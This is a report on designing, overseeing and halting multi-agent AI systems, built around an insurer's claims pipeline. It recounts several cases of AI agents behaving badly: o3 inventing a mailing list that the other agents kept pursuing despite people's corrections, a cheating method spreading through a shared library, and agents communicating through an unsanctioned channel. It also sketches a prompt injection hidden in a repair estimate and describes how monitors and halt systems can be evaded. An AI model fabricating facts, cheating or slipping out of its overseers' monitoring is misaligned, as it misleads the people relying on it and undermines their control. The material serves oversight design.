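Blackboards make reading the new bottleneck. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) mainly objects that blackboards, though they cope better with failed agents, don't reduce the amount each agent has to read or stop work of unknown quality from burying the useful parts. At 270 claims an hour and 6,000 tokens of reports per claim, a store shared by the whole department would grow by 1.6 million tokens an hour. The insurer should give each claim its own area and let workers read only that area.

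Agents that coordinate through a store also have no built-in point at which to stop. Anthropic warns of loops in which one agent writes a finding, a second responds, and the first responds to the response, using tokens without making progress. Its remedies include a time limit, a rule that stops the work after several rounds without new findings, and an agent that decides when the answer is good enough, though adding that agent reintroduces a small coordinator.

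### Queues and stores combined

The largest systems of 2026 without a coordinator combine a store with a way for agents to take tasks. Mao, Gu and colleagues built one for coding work, called DeLM, and describe it in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026). The first agent lists its own part of the job and suggests parts for the others. After that, any agent can add a task or take an open one. The queue software ensures that each task has only one owner and shows who is working on what. Agents post short findings as soon as they are usable and attach longer files that others can open if they need them.

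The researchers compared DeLM with single agents and with the same agents using their built-in subagents on ten long command-line tasks.

| System | Success, GPT-6 Astra | Minutes | Cost | Success, Claude Opus 5.5 | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.7% | 27 | $9.01 | 81.7% | 131 | $20.31 |
| Main agent with subagents | 71.7% | 20 | $25.80 | 80.0% | 139 | $30.88 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0% | 17 | $13.65 | 93.3% | 65 | $17.91 |
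| DeLM, four agents | 81.7% | 13 | $23.90 | 89.2% | 53 | $29.98 |

Two agents without a coordinator were faster and more accurate than a main agent with subagents, and cost about half as much. When the two agents could not see who was working on what, they lost the whole speed advantage and became slower than one agent. Replacing the store with direct messages removed nearly all of the speed advantage.

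These results cover ten tasks chosen for their length, and in some rows the success rates varied by more than ten points between runs. On a second set of ten tasks, subagents cut Claude Code's success rate from 71.7% to 50.0%, often because a time limit ended the run while the main agent was still waiting for them, so that comparison partly measures a software setting.

Each DeLM agent also submits its own complete solution, and the success rate is an average over all of them. Someone still has to choose which one to use. In three of the four main comparisons, four agents scored lower than two. Mao and colleagues also warn that a defect in one shared component could end up in several solutions.

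Zhan and colleagues used many more agents, up to 1,024. The agents had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, without internet access. They all received the same instructions, except that each had its own number. Agents announced the area they were taking on a shared board, wrote code, compared it with the original program and merged it through a Git platform.

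| Agents | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% |
| 128 | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | 55.1% |

The last step used eight times as many agents to gain about four points. Some agents began to specialise in merging other agents' code, although nobody had told them to. Zhan and colleagues did not test a team with a coordinator, so the experiment shows that a team of this size can work without one, but not that it works better that way. They also did not give the single agent as much computation as the team. Mao and colleagues reached 50.0% on the same program in two hours with four agents and a different model, so the number of agents is not the main factor.

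Both systems control how much agents have to read. Zhan and colleagues limit most board entries to 100 characters. DeLM shows an agent only what is new since it last looked, and its store averaged under 15,000 tokens at the end of a task.

### The contact list that never existed

Shared state typically fails when every agent accepts a false entry. The best-known case comes from AI Village, a public experiment that gives AI models their own computers, internet access and a group chat. In 2025, four agents were organising a live reading of a story they had written. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* recounts how one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people.

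o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one whose name described it as an export of 93 contacts. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents. People told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, and they went on searching. Claude Opus 4 finally "rebuilt" it from its own mailbox, which produced a list of the agents themselves and the help desk. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts the loss at more than eight hours of every agent's time.

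The file made the invented list look like a fact, but the agents had also written the list into their private memories, so deleting the file would not have been enough to remove it. In a message preserved in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the project's staff told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the list and that all of them had then recorded it.

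Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why such errors last. During a session, an agent can check a doubtful claim against its action log. After several rounds of summaries, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as true.

Tekofsky cautions that AI Village shows what can happen but not how often it does, and reports that GPT-5.2 had not invented resources in this way. Newer models have still spread bad entries. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents in which a way of cheating spread through a shared library in 27 minutes, and the agents that objected could not remove it.

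In the claims system, the documents worker might invent the statement "customer confirmed the accident date by phone". If the fraud and pricing workers repeat it, the file appears to contain three confirmations, but all three come from the documents worker and there was no phone call.

Mao and colleagues ask agents to label each entry as a fact or a failed attempt and to give evidence for it. An agent that finds an error adds a correction, which the others must deal with before they finish. This is a good format, but the agents choose the labels themselves, and o3 would presumably have labelled its mailing list a fact. The insurer should also have code reject any factual entry that doesn't link to a tool result, a document or a recorded call. A link to another agent's entry shouldn't count. When someone corrects an entry, the system should alert every agent that has read the original, because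 the error may already be in their notes.

### Bidding for work

In Smith's contract net, the agent that has a task becomes its manager and looks for a contractor:

1. The manager announces the task, the qualifications it requires and a deadline for bids.
2. Agents that are free and qualified reply with a bid, such as a price or a completion time.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract.
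4. The contractor does the work and reports back. It may announce parts of the task as contracts of its own.

The manager of each task and the agents that bid on it determine who does the work, so no central agent has to know what every agent can do or how busy it is. Salemi and colleagues' helpers came close to this by volunteering for requests, but they didn't compete, and the main agent could use all their answers.

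The extra messages can create a worse bottleneck than the one they replace. Suppose the claims coordinator announces each subtask to its 13 workers and five of them bid. If the coordinator spends 2 seconds reading each bid, it adds 10 seconds to every result, and its limit falls from 90 claims an hour to 45. Code could compare the bids almost instantly if they contained only numbers.

Even honest bids can mislead, because a model that overestimates its ability will promise more than a better-informed rival. Choosing the best promise therefore tends to select the most overconfident worker. The manager should rank workers by their results on past claims and use bids only for facts that workers can report most reliably, such as when they will be free.

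*DEALS* (2026) describes a simpler alternative without bids. Each agent has its own queues, and either does a task itself or forwards it to a neighbour, which makes the same choice. An insurer that tried this would need a limit on forwarding, or agents might keep forwarding a difficult claim instead of processing it.

The insurer has little reason to hold auctions among its four interchangeable types of worker. Bidding makes more sense for the repair. If 12 garages have their own agents, each agent knows its garage's prices and free days better than the insurer does, and can offer to fix the door by Thursday for €1,600. The record of the bidding is unusually informative because it includes the offers the insurer turned down as well as the one it accepted. But if the winning garage subcontracts the paintwork, that part of the record belongs to the garage.

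### Shared infrastructure can fail too

A system that distributes coordination among agents can still have a single point of failure. If all workers take tasks from one queue, the system stops when the queue does. Anthropic notes that the failure of a message bus's router halts everything, and recommends shared state to teams that can't accept a single point of failure. With shared state, any agent can stop while the others continue. But if that state is kept in one database on one server, all the agents depend on that server.

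Suppose three coordinators are each down 1% of the time and fail independently. All three would be down together for less than three seconds a month. If they share a store that is down 0.1% of the time, the system stops for 43 minutes a month, nearly all of it because of the store.

The exchange is still usually worthwhile. Queues, routers and databases are ordinary software, and engineers have decades of experience running several copies of them and using leader election to decide which copy is in charge. They also do the same thing every time, so the insurer can test them more thoroughly than a language model. But they don't protect against the errors of judgement that identical coordinators share.

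### A combination for the claims system

Anthropic observes that working systems often mix patterns, and the insurer probably should too. Door claims don't depend on one another, so the insurer doesn't need a top coordinator to hand them out. Ordinary code can send each new claim to whichever of the three group coordinators has the shortest queue. Each coordinator finishes 72 claims an hour, for a total of 216. No agent sees all the claims, but a database search can look for patterns across them, such as the same photograph in two claims.

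If this is still too slow, the next step is to let all 39 workers take subtasks from one queue. Collision claims can still have a coordinator, with a shared store for each claim, so that workers see one another's findings while one agent remains responsible for the result. A bus becomes useful when other departments want to react to events in claims, and bidding becomes useful when outside firms do some of the work.

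None of these designs determines who may approve a payment or stop the system. That authority stays with the insurer's claims manager unless the insurer deliberately changes it.

| Design | What moves | Bottleneck that goes | Bottleneck that appears | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of coordinators | Decisions, to a coordinator for each group | One coordinator checking every result | The top coordinator, if every claim goes through it | A log for each coordinator, with only summaries at the top |
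| Shared task queue | Assigning work, to the queue and the workers | Handing out tasks | Competition for locks, and checking if one agent still does it | Who took each task, when, and the result |
| Message bus | Passing information, to the router | Relaying messages through the coordinator | The router, and events it loses | Every event, but not why an agent ignored one |
| Shared store | Passing information and keeping the record, to the store | Relaying findings through the coordinator | Reading, and false entries that spread | Every finding and correction, if agents can't overwrite them |
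| Bidding | Choosing a worker, to each task's manager and the bidders | Keeping track of what every agent can do | Announcing tasks and comparing bids | Announcements, bids and awards, spread among the managers |

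## Keeping distributed coordination visible and stoppable

With three group coordinators and no agent above them, the insurer can finish 216 claims an hour, but no agent sees every claim. People must still be able to follow what the agents do and stop them. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that some systems can't be controlled this way because they need central and local authority at the same time.

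### Perrow's dilemma

In a complex system, the people nearest a problem usually understand it best, so they need the authority to investigate and improvise. In a tightly coupled system there is no time for that, and staff have to respond at once as the centre has prescribed.

A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so central authority suits it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can leave decisions to its departments. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Its operators would have to follow procedures without question and also recognise when to abandon them, and Perrow didn't think an organisation could demand both.

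Researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few serious accidents, replied that some organisations manage it. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, describes aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres where a formal hierarchy runs the routine work, but the people with the most relevant skill take charge when the pace rises. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can halt operations.

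Karl Weick explained how distributed coordination can work in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987). The organisation first centralises by training everyone in the same goals and assumptions. People can then make local decisions that fit together without waiting for orders. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-authors are less convinced, because decisions that are each correct locally can still combine to cause an accident.

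An insurer can share rules with its agents much faster than a navy can train sailors. When the insurer changes the prompt, all 39 worker agents have the new rule on their next claim, but a mistake in the prompt reaches them just as quickly. Sailors also learn over months when a rule doesn't fit, whereas agents often carry out a bad instruction unless someone has told them to challenge it.

A prompt also influences an agent's behavior without guaranteeing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access until it had added new safeguards. The reply to Perrow therefore applies best to AI agents if ordinary software enforces the shared rules and the agents decide everything else.

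*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) expresses this division as two functions. In simplified form, they are

π(state) = (agent, proposed action)

κ(state, proposed action, time) = next state

The function π determines which agent acts and what it proposes. The function κ determines what happens to the proposal and updates the audit log and the queue for human review. An insurer could replace a coordinator with a task queue by changing π and leaving κ as it was, so the payment limits and the log would work as before.

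The insurer can also copy the sailor's right to stop work by letting any worker put a claim on hold and only a person release it. This takes little reviewer time if false alarms are rare. If each of four workers wrongly holds 1% of claims, the share wrongly held is 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%, or between eight and nine claims an hour. That would use up most of one reviewer's 14 reviews. At 0.1% per worker, less than one claim an hour would be wrongly held.

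Perrow's dilemma is milder for car claims than for a reactor, because the insurer can hold a payment for a day while someone investigates.

### Permissions that narrow at each handoff

An agent should never pass on more permissions than it has itself. If P₀ is the first set of permissions in a chain, then

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

so no agent further down the chain can do anything that P₀ didn't allow. The same rule applies to time. A permission should expire no later than the one it came from.

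Suppose the insurer lets three agents handle small claims without a coordinator. Claim 21655 is for a dented wing, and the garage's estimate is €1,180. The intake software, which is ordinary code, issues the first permission under a rule that the head of claims approved. This permission covers only this claim, allows one payment of up to €2,500, and expires at 14:20.

| Time | Agent and job | May use | May pass on | Log entry |
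|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | checks-51d2: examine the documents and look for fraud | Claim file, database of past claims | Claim file, policy and price databases, one payment up to €2,500 | Event 1, prompted by intake. Opened the form, photographs and estimate. "No conflict found." Passed on a limit of €1,180 |
| 14:04 | pricing-0b97: confirm cover and price the repair | Claim file, policy and price databases | One payment up to €1,180 | Event 2, prompted by event 1. "Covered. Paint charged twice. Fair price €1,050." Passed on a limit of €1,050 |
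| 14:08 | payments-c3e8: request the payment | One payment up to €1,050, to the garage named in the file | Nothing | Event 3, prompted by event 2. Requested €1,050 |

The payment system traces the permission back to the head of claims' rule. It confirms that the permission is still valid, nobody has halted the claim and the garage has not yet received the money. Then it pays €1,050 and logs the payment as event 4.

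The table separates using a permission from passing it on because the first agent never needs to pay anyone. Without that distinction, the first agent would have to be able to make payments itself just so that the third agent could receive permission to make them.

Narrow permissions also limit the damage from a deceived agent. Suppose the estimate contains a hidden instruction to approve €2,400. A deceived pricing agent can pass on a limit of only €1,180, so the insurer overpays by at most €130, but if the first agent is deceived, the next one could still receive the full €2,500. The protection is therefore weakest at the start of the chain, where agents read the least trustworthy material.

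Narrowing can also fail when work branches. If a coordinator with a €2,500 limit starts three workers and gives each a €2,500 limit, no worker's limit exceeds the coordinator's, but together they can spend €7,500. The payment system has to keep one running total for the claim.

*Agent orchestration needs coordination guarantees, not just coordination channels*, a set of personal notes, points out that agents in a long chain can also share perfectly consistent information and still leave nobody clearly responsible for what the last one does. One of its remedies is to renew authority along the chain. The insurer could require new permission from the intake software or a person after every third handoff.

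### Checking each consequential action

The payment system's check uses three things. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do, writes the decision d as

d = B(A, P, S)

where A is the requested action, P the policy and S the current state. The design makes each decision separately, and guarantees nothing about how decisions relate across agents except what P and S contain. If S includes the running total for claim 21655, the check can reject a second payment. If it doesn't, two payments that are each within the limit both go through.

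A retry also needs a new check and can't rely on the earlier approval. If the payment system times out at 14:08 and the agent tries again at 14:25, the permission has expired and a handler may have halted the claim by then.

These checks have to run outside the agents, including the coordinator. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system of agents that improve programs. The system keeps its records outside the orchestrator because the orchestrator is also an autonomous agent. Small programs called hooks run before and after every tool call and whenever a subagent starts or stops. Some maintain the task list, and others allow or block tool calls. If one rule crashes, the software logs the crash, skips that rule and still runs the others.

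Skipping a broken rule keeps one fault from disabling all the rules, but a skipped rule can't block anything. The insurer should hold a payment whenever a check on it crashes or times out.

### Joining the records of one claim

Every log entry for the dented wing includes the claim number and the event that prompted the entry, so software can join the logs of all three agents into one history, even though no agent saw all of it. If a worker finds something that affects several claims, such as a garage charging twice for paint, the entry needs the numbers of all those claims.

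Somebody could still alter the history afterwards. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has a central service check each message and the sender's authority before adding it to an evidence log. (The protocol calls this service a "Coordinator", though it doesn't plan any work.) Stronger versions link the entries with a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data:

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

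If someone changes event 1, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the insurer should also send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, every hour.

The joined log also provides a graph of who may have influenced whom. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from each step to any later step that used its output. Following the arrows backwards shows where a statement came from. In the example of the invented phone call, all three "confirmations" lead back to the documents worker. Following the arrows forwards shows which other claims the false statement reached.

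A logged read shows that information passed from one agent to another, but the reader may have ignored it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) therefore uses intervention to test influence among agents that read what others have left in a shared store.

The insurer could do the same with a copy of a claim, running the fraud worker 20 times with the phone call entry in the file and 20 times without it. If the worker clears the claim in 18 runs with the entry and 6 without, the entry almost certainly affected its decisions. A single run of each would show little, because the worker's answers vary between runs.

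Different people need different views of this record. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) found that early builders of multi-agent systems mean different things by transparency. A duty manager needs to see which claims are stuck and which agents are running, while an investigator needs the original inputs. Both would need software to filter a graph with thousands of arrows by claim before they could use it.

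### Comparing the designed topology with the observed one

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel. An organisation therefore has to compare the communication topology it designed with the one it observes.

The claims system has 39 workers, each linked to one of three coordinators, so 39 of the 42 × 41 / 2 = 861 possible pairs of agents are linked. Code can list the pairs that exchanged information in the past day and report any that aren't among those 39. It should count two workers as having exchanged information if one reads a file that the other wrote, even if they never message each other.

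The agents' own logs are a poor source for this list, because an agent that uses an unplanned channel may not log it. *AgentSight* (2025) monitors agents from the operating system and the network. An agent has to go through the operating system to open a file or start a program, and its requests to the model cross the network. The monitor therefore also detects programs that an agent's programs start. It covers only machines where the insurer has installed it, so a message board on an outside website would appear only as a connection to that site. For most workers, the simplest precaution is to block such connections.

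### A halt that reaches every agent

A stop order sent through the coordinator never reaches the workers if the coordinator has crashed. A worker might also pass the order on to its existing subagents and then start a new one, which would not receive it.

Blocking something that every agent needs is more dependable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system for stopping a job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers every research workload that uses a model's output. Model output also stops if the system itself goes down.

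According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitor stops a job by sending its identifier to the system. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission, finds it has been revoked, and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

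This design can stop agents that nobody has listed, because an agent several levels down still can't take another step without the model. It works only if each new agent inherits the job's identifier and can't reach a model by another route. Refusing model output doesn't stop ordinary programs, so if an agent has started a script that sends refusal letters, the script will keep running.

The insurer's stop procedure should therefore have several steps:

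1. Mark the claim, group or whole system as halted in a store that agents can't change.
2. Refuse to start new agents for the halted work.
3. Refuse further model requests, payments and other tool calls.
4. End the running agents and every program they have started.
5. List anything that is still running and alert the duty manager.

The order matters because if code began by listing the running agents and ending them one by one, a new agent could start after it made the list.

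At 216 claims an hour, about two claims finish during the 35 seconds it takes to stop the system. Detecting a problem usually takes much longer. The fraud-warning alarm described earlier goes off after 100 claims without a warning, which takes 28 minutes at this rate. Halving the stopping time would mean one fewer claim finishes before the system stops, while halving the alarm's threshold would mean 50 fewer. But the alarm would then go off by chance far more often, since the probability of 50 claims in a row without a warning is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, even when nothing is wrong.

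A stop service that halts every agent when it fails is a deliberate single point of failure. If the insurer's stop service were down 0.1% of the time, it would halt the agents for 43 minutes a month and delay about 155 claims. That delay is acceptable for car repairs, but a halt could be dangerous if the agents were directing ambulances. Such a system would need a safe way for people to continue the work by hand.

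The insurer should test the halt on a copy of the system. It can give one worker a long database query, have another start a subagent one second before the halt, and crash a coordinator at the same moment. The payment system should accept nothing from any of them after the deadline.

### Workers whose coordinator has gone

A worker becomes an orphan if its coordinator crashes and no other agent takes over. It may keep searching databases and spending money on a claim that somebody has since closed. A time limit prevents this, but the harness has to enforce it, because a worker can't check the time while it waits for a long model response.

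Suppose the coordinator renews each worker's permission every 30 seconds, and the permission lapses 90 seconds after the last renewal. In the worst case, the coordinator crashes just before a renewal is due. Its lease as leader can last another 30 seconds, and the standby then needs 15 seconds to load the open claims. The standby is ready 75 seconds after the last renewal, so it can renew the permissions before they lapse, and the workers keep working. If no standby takes over, the workers stop within 90 seconds of the last renewal.

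A 60-second limit would end useful work during an ordinary takeover, while a one-hour limit would leave orphaned workers running for most of that hour. When the harness ends a worker, it should save the worker's unfinished report so that a later worker can use it.

A subagent's permissions must expire no later than those of the worker that started it. Otherwise, each level could keep the one below it running after the coordinator is gone. In a system without a coordinator, the task queue can set the time limit, such as the 300 seconds a worker gets for each task.

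### Effects that no single agent reveals

All these checks could work perfectly on every agent and still miss a problem, Jeremiah Bohr argues in *Coordination transparency* (*AI & Society*, 2026). He writes that supervising machines with tools designed for human decisions creates "governance illusions", in which an interface appears to offer control while the outcome depends on how agents interact. He proposes logging interactions, monitoring coordination live, adding points where people can intervene, and setting boundaries on what agents may do.

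An invented example shows the kind of effect he means. Suppose the pricing worker accepts any estimate within 5% of the average recent payment for the same repair. The garages' agents learn which estimates succeed and ask for 5% more each month. After a year, a €1,000 repair costs

€1,000 × 1.05¹² = €1,796

Every estimate followed the rule, and a reviewer looking at one claim would see a price close to the recent average. The insurer would notice only if it compared average payments with something outside the loop, such as the manufacturer's price for the part.

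Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations. According to OwnYourAI's *Coordination Transparency*, a software vendor's summary of Bohr's article, stations that adopted pricing software raised their margins by 15% on average. The increase appeared only where all local stations had adopted it. The underlying study, by the economists Assad, Clark and colleagues, had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, so the comparison is indirect.

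The petrol example supports Bohr's claim that checks on one seller at a time can miss the effect. It gives less support to his first remedy, because the programs didn't need to send each other messages. Each could watch its competitors' prices, so a log of messages would have been empty. Supervisors also have to record what agents observe and measure results across the whole market, such as margins.

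Bohr's argument is theoretical, and the petrol study doesn't test whether his four remedies work. Checks on single agents are still worth having. The wrong payment of €1,840 happened because one coordinator dismissed a warning, and a check on that decision would have stopped it. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests monitoring whole runs as well, because OpenAI added such monitoring before it restored access.

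An insurer can test for interaction effects in its own system. Suppose that, in separate tests, the documents worker misses 5% of planted false claims and the fraud worker misses 10%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same claim in about five of every 1,000 cases. If both miss 20 in 1,000 when they work together, the insurer can repeat the test with each worker's findings hidden from the other. A fall to five would suggest that one worker's findings mislead the other. If the number stays at 20, the workers probably share blind spots, or some of the claims are hard for any reader to catch.

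### When several organisations own the agents

In the example of rising repair prices, the insurer can't inspect the garages' agents or switch them off. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance, according to how far the interacting agents are under common control. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents may interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. The table applies these tiers to the insurer.

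| Task | One owner | Several owners with agreed rules | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents | The insurer stops them all | Each owner stops its own, and a shared platform may be able to block the rest | Each owner stops its own |
| Withdraw permissions | The insurer withdraws any of them | The insurer closes its own systems, and the rules may oblige others to follow | The insurer closes its own systems |
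| Reconstruct events | One joined log | Shared messages, plus any logs that the rules require owners to hand over | Messages that the insurer sent or received |
| Find who answers | The head of claims | The owner named in the agreement | The owner, if anyone can identify it |

Suppose the insurer halts a claim at 10:00, but the garage's agent ordered a new door at 9:50 and its paint supplier's agent is already mixing the colour. The insurer can cancel its payment, but the work continues until the garage and the paint supplier stop it. Their contract should require each agent to confirm a cancellation within a set time, hold the garage responsible for its subcontractors, and state who pays for the door.

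The insurer also loses its joined log at the boundary. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes a possible remedy called Talea, in which agents exchange signed records. Each record's address depends on its content, so changing the record changes its address. A garage that joins a repair late could reconstruct earlier decisions from the records it has permission to see. Talea's coordination software runs in a test environment, but parts of the commercial system exist only as designs. The paper leaves open whether such a shared record works better than piecing together evidence from each firm's own services.

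Sharing has a drawback when the firms compete. If the insurer gets an offer of €1,550 from one garage and asks another to match it, the counter-offer reveals something about the first garage's price. Software can't easily keep a rival's offer secret while an agent uses it to negotiate, though it can easily hide a fixed item such as a customer's phone number.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* warns that current risk management isn't equipped for systems whose parts belong to different organisations. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* proposes remedies including registries of AI models, a unique identifier for each system and central reporting of incidents. These would help the insurer find the owner of a misbehaving agent, but the owner would still have to stop it.

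A shared platform can sometimes halt agents it doesn't own. The Swedish research institute SIPRI cites the 2010 flash crash, when interactions between high-speed trading programs contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market. SIPRI puts the cost at about $1 trillion, though most prices recovered the same day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange owned none of those programs, but its automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

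If the insurer and its garages deal through a shared marketplace, they could give its operator a similar power to suspend new repair contracts. They would have to agree beforehand who may use it, for how long, and what happens to repairs already under way. An open network may have no such operator, so the insurer should be able to disconnect its own agents and arrange repairs by phone.
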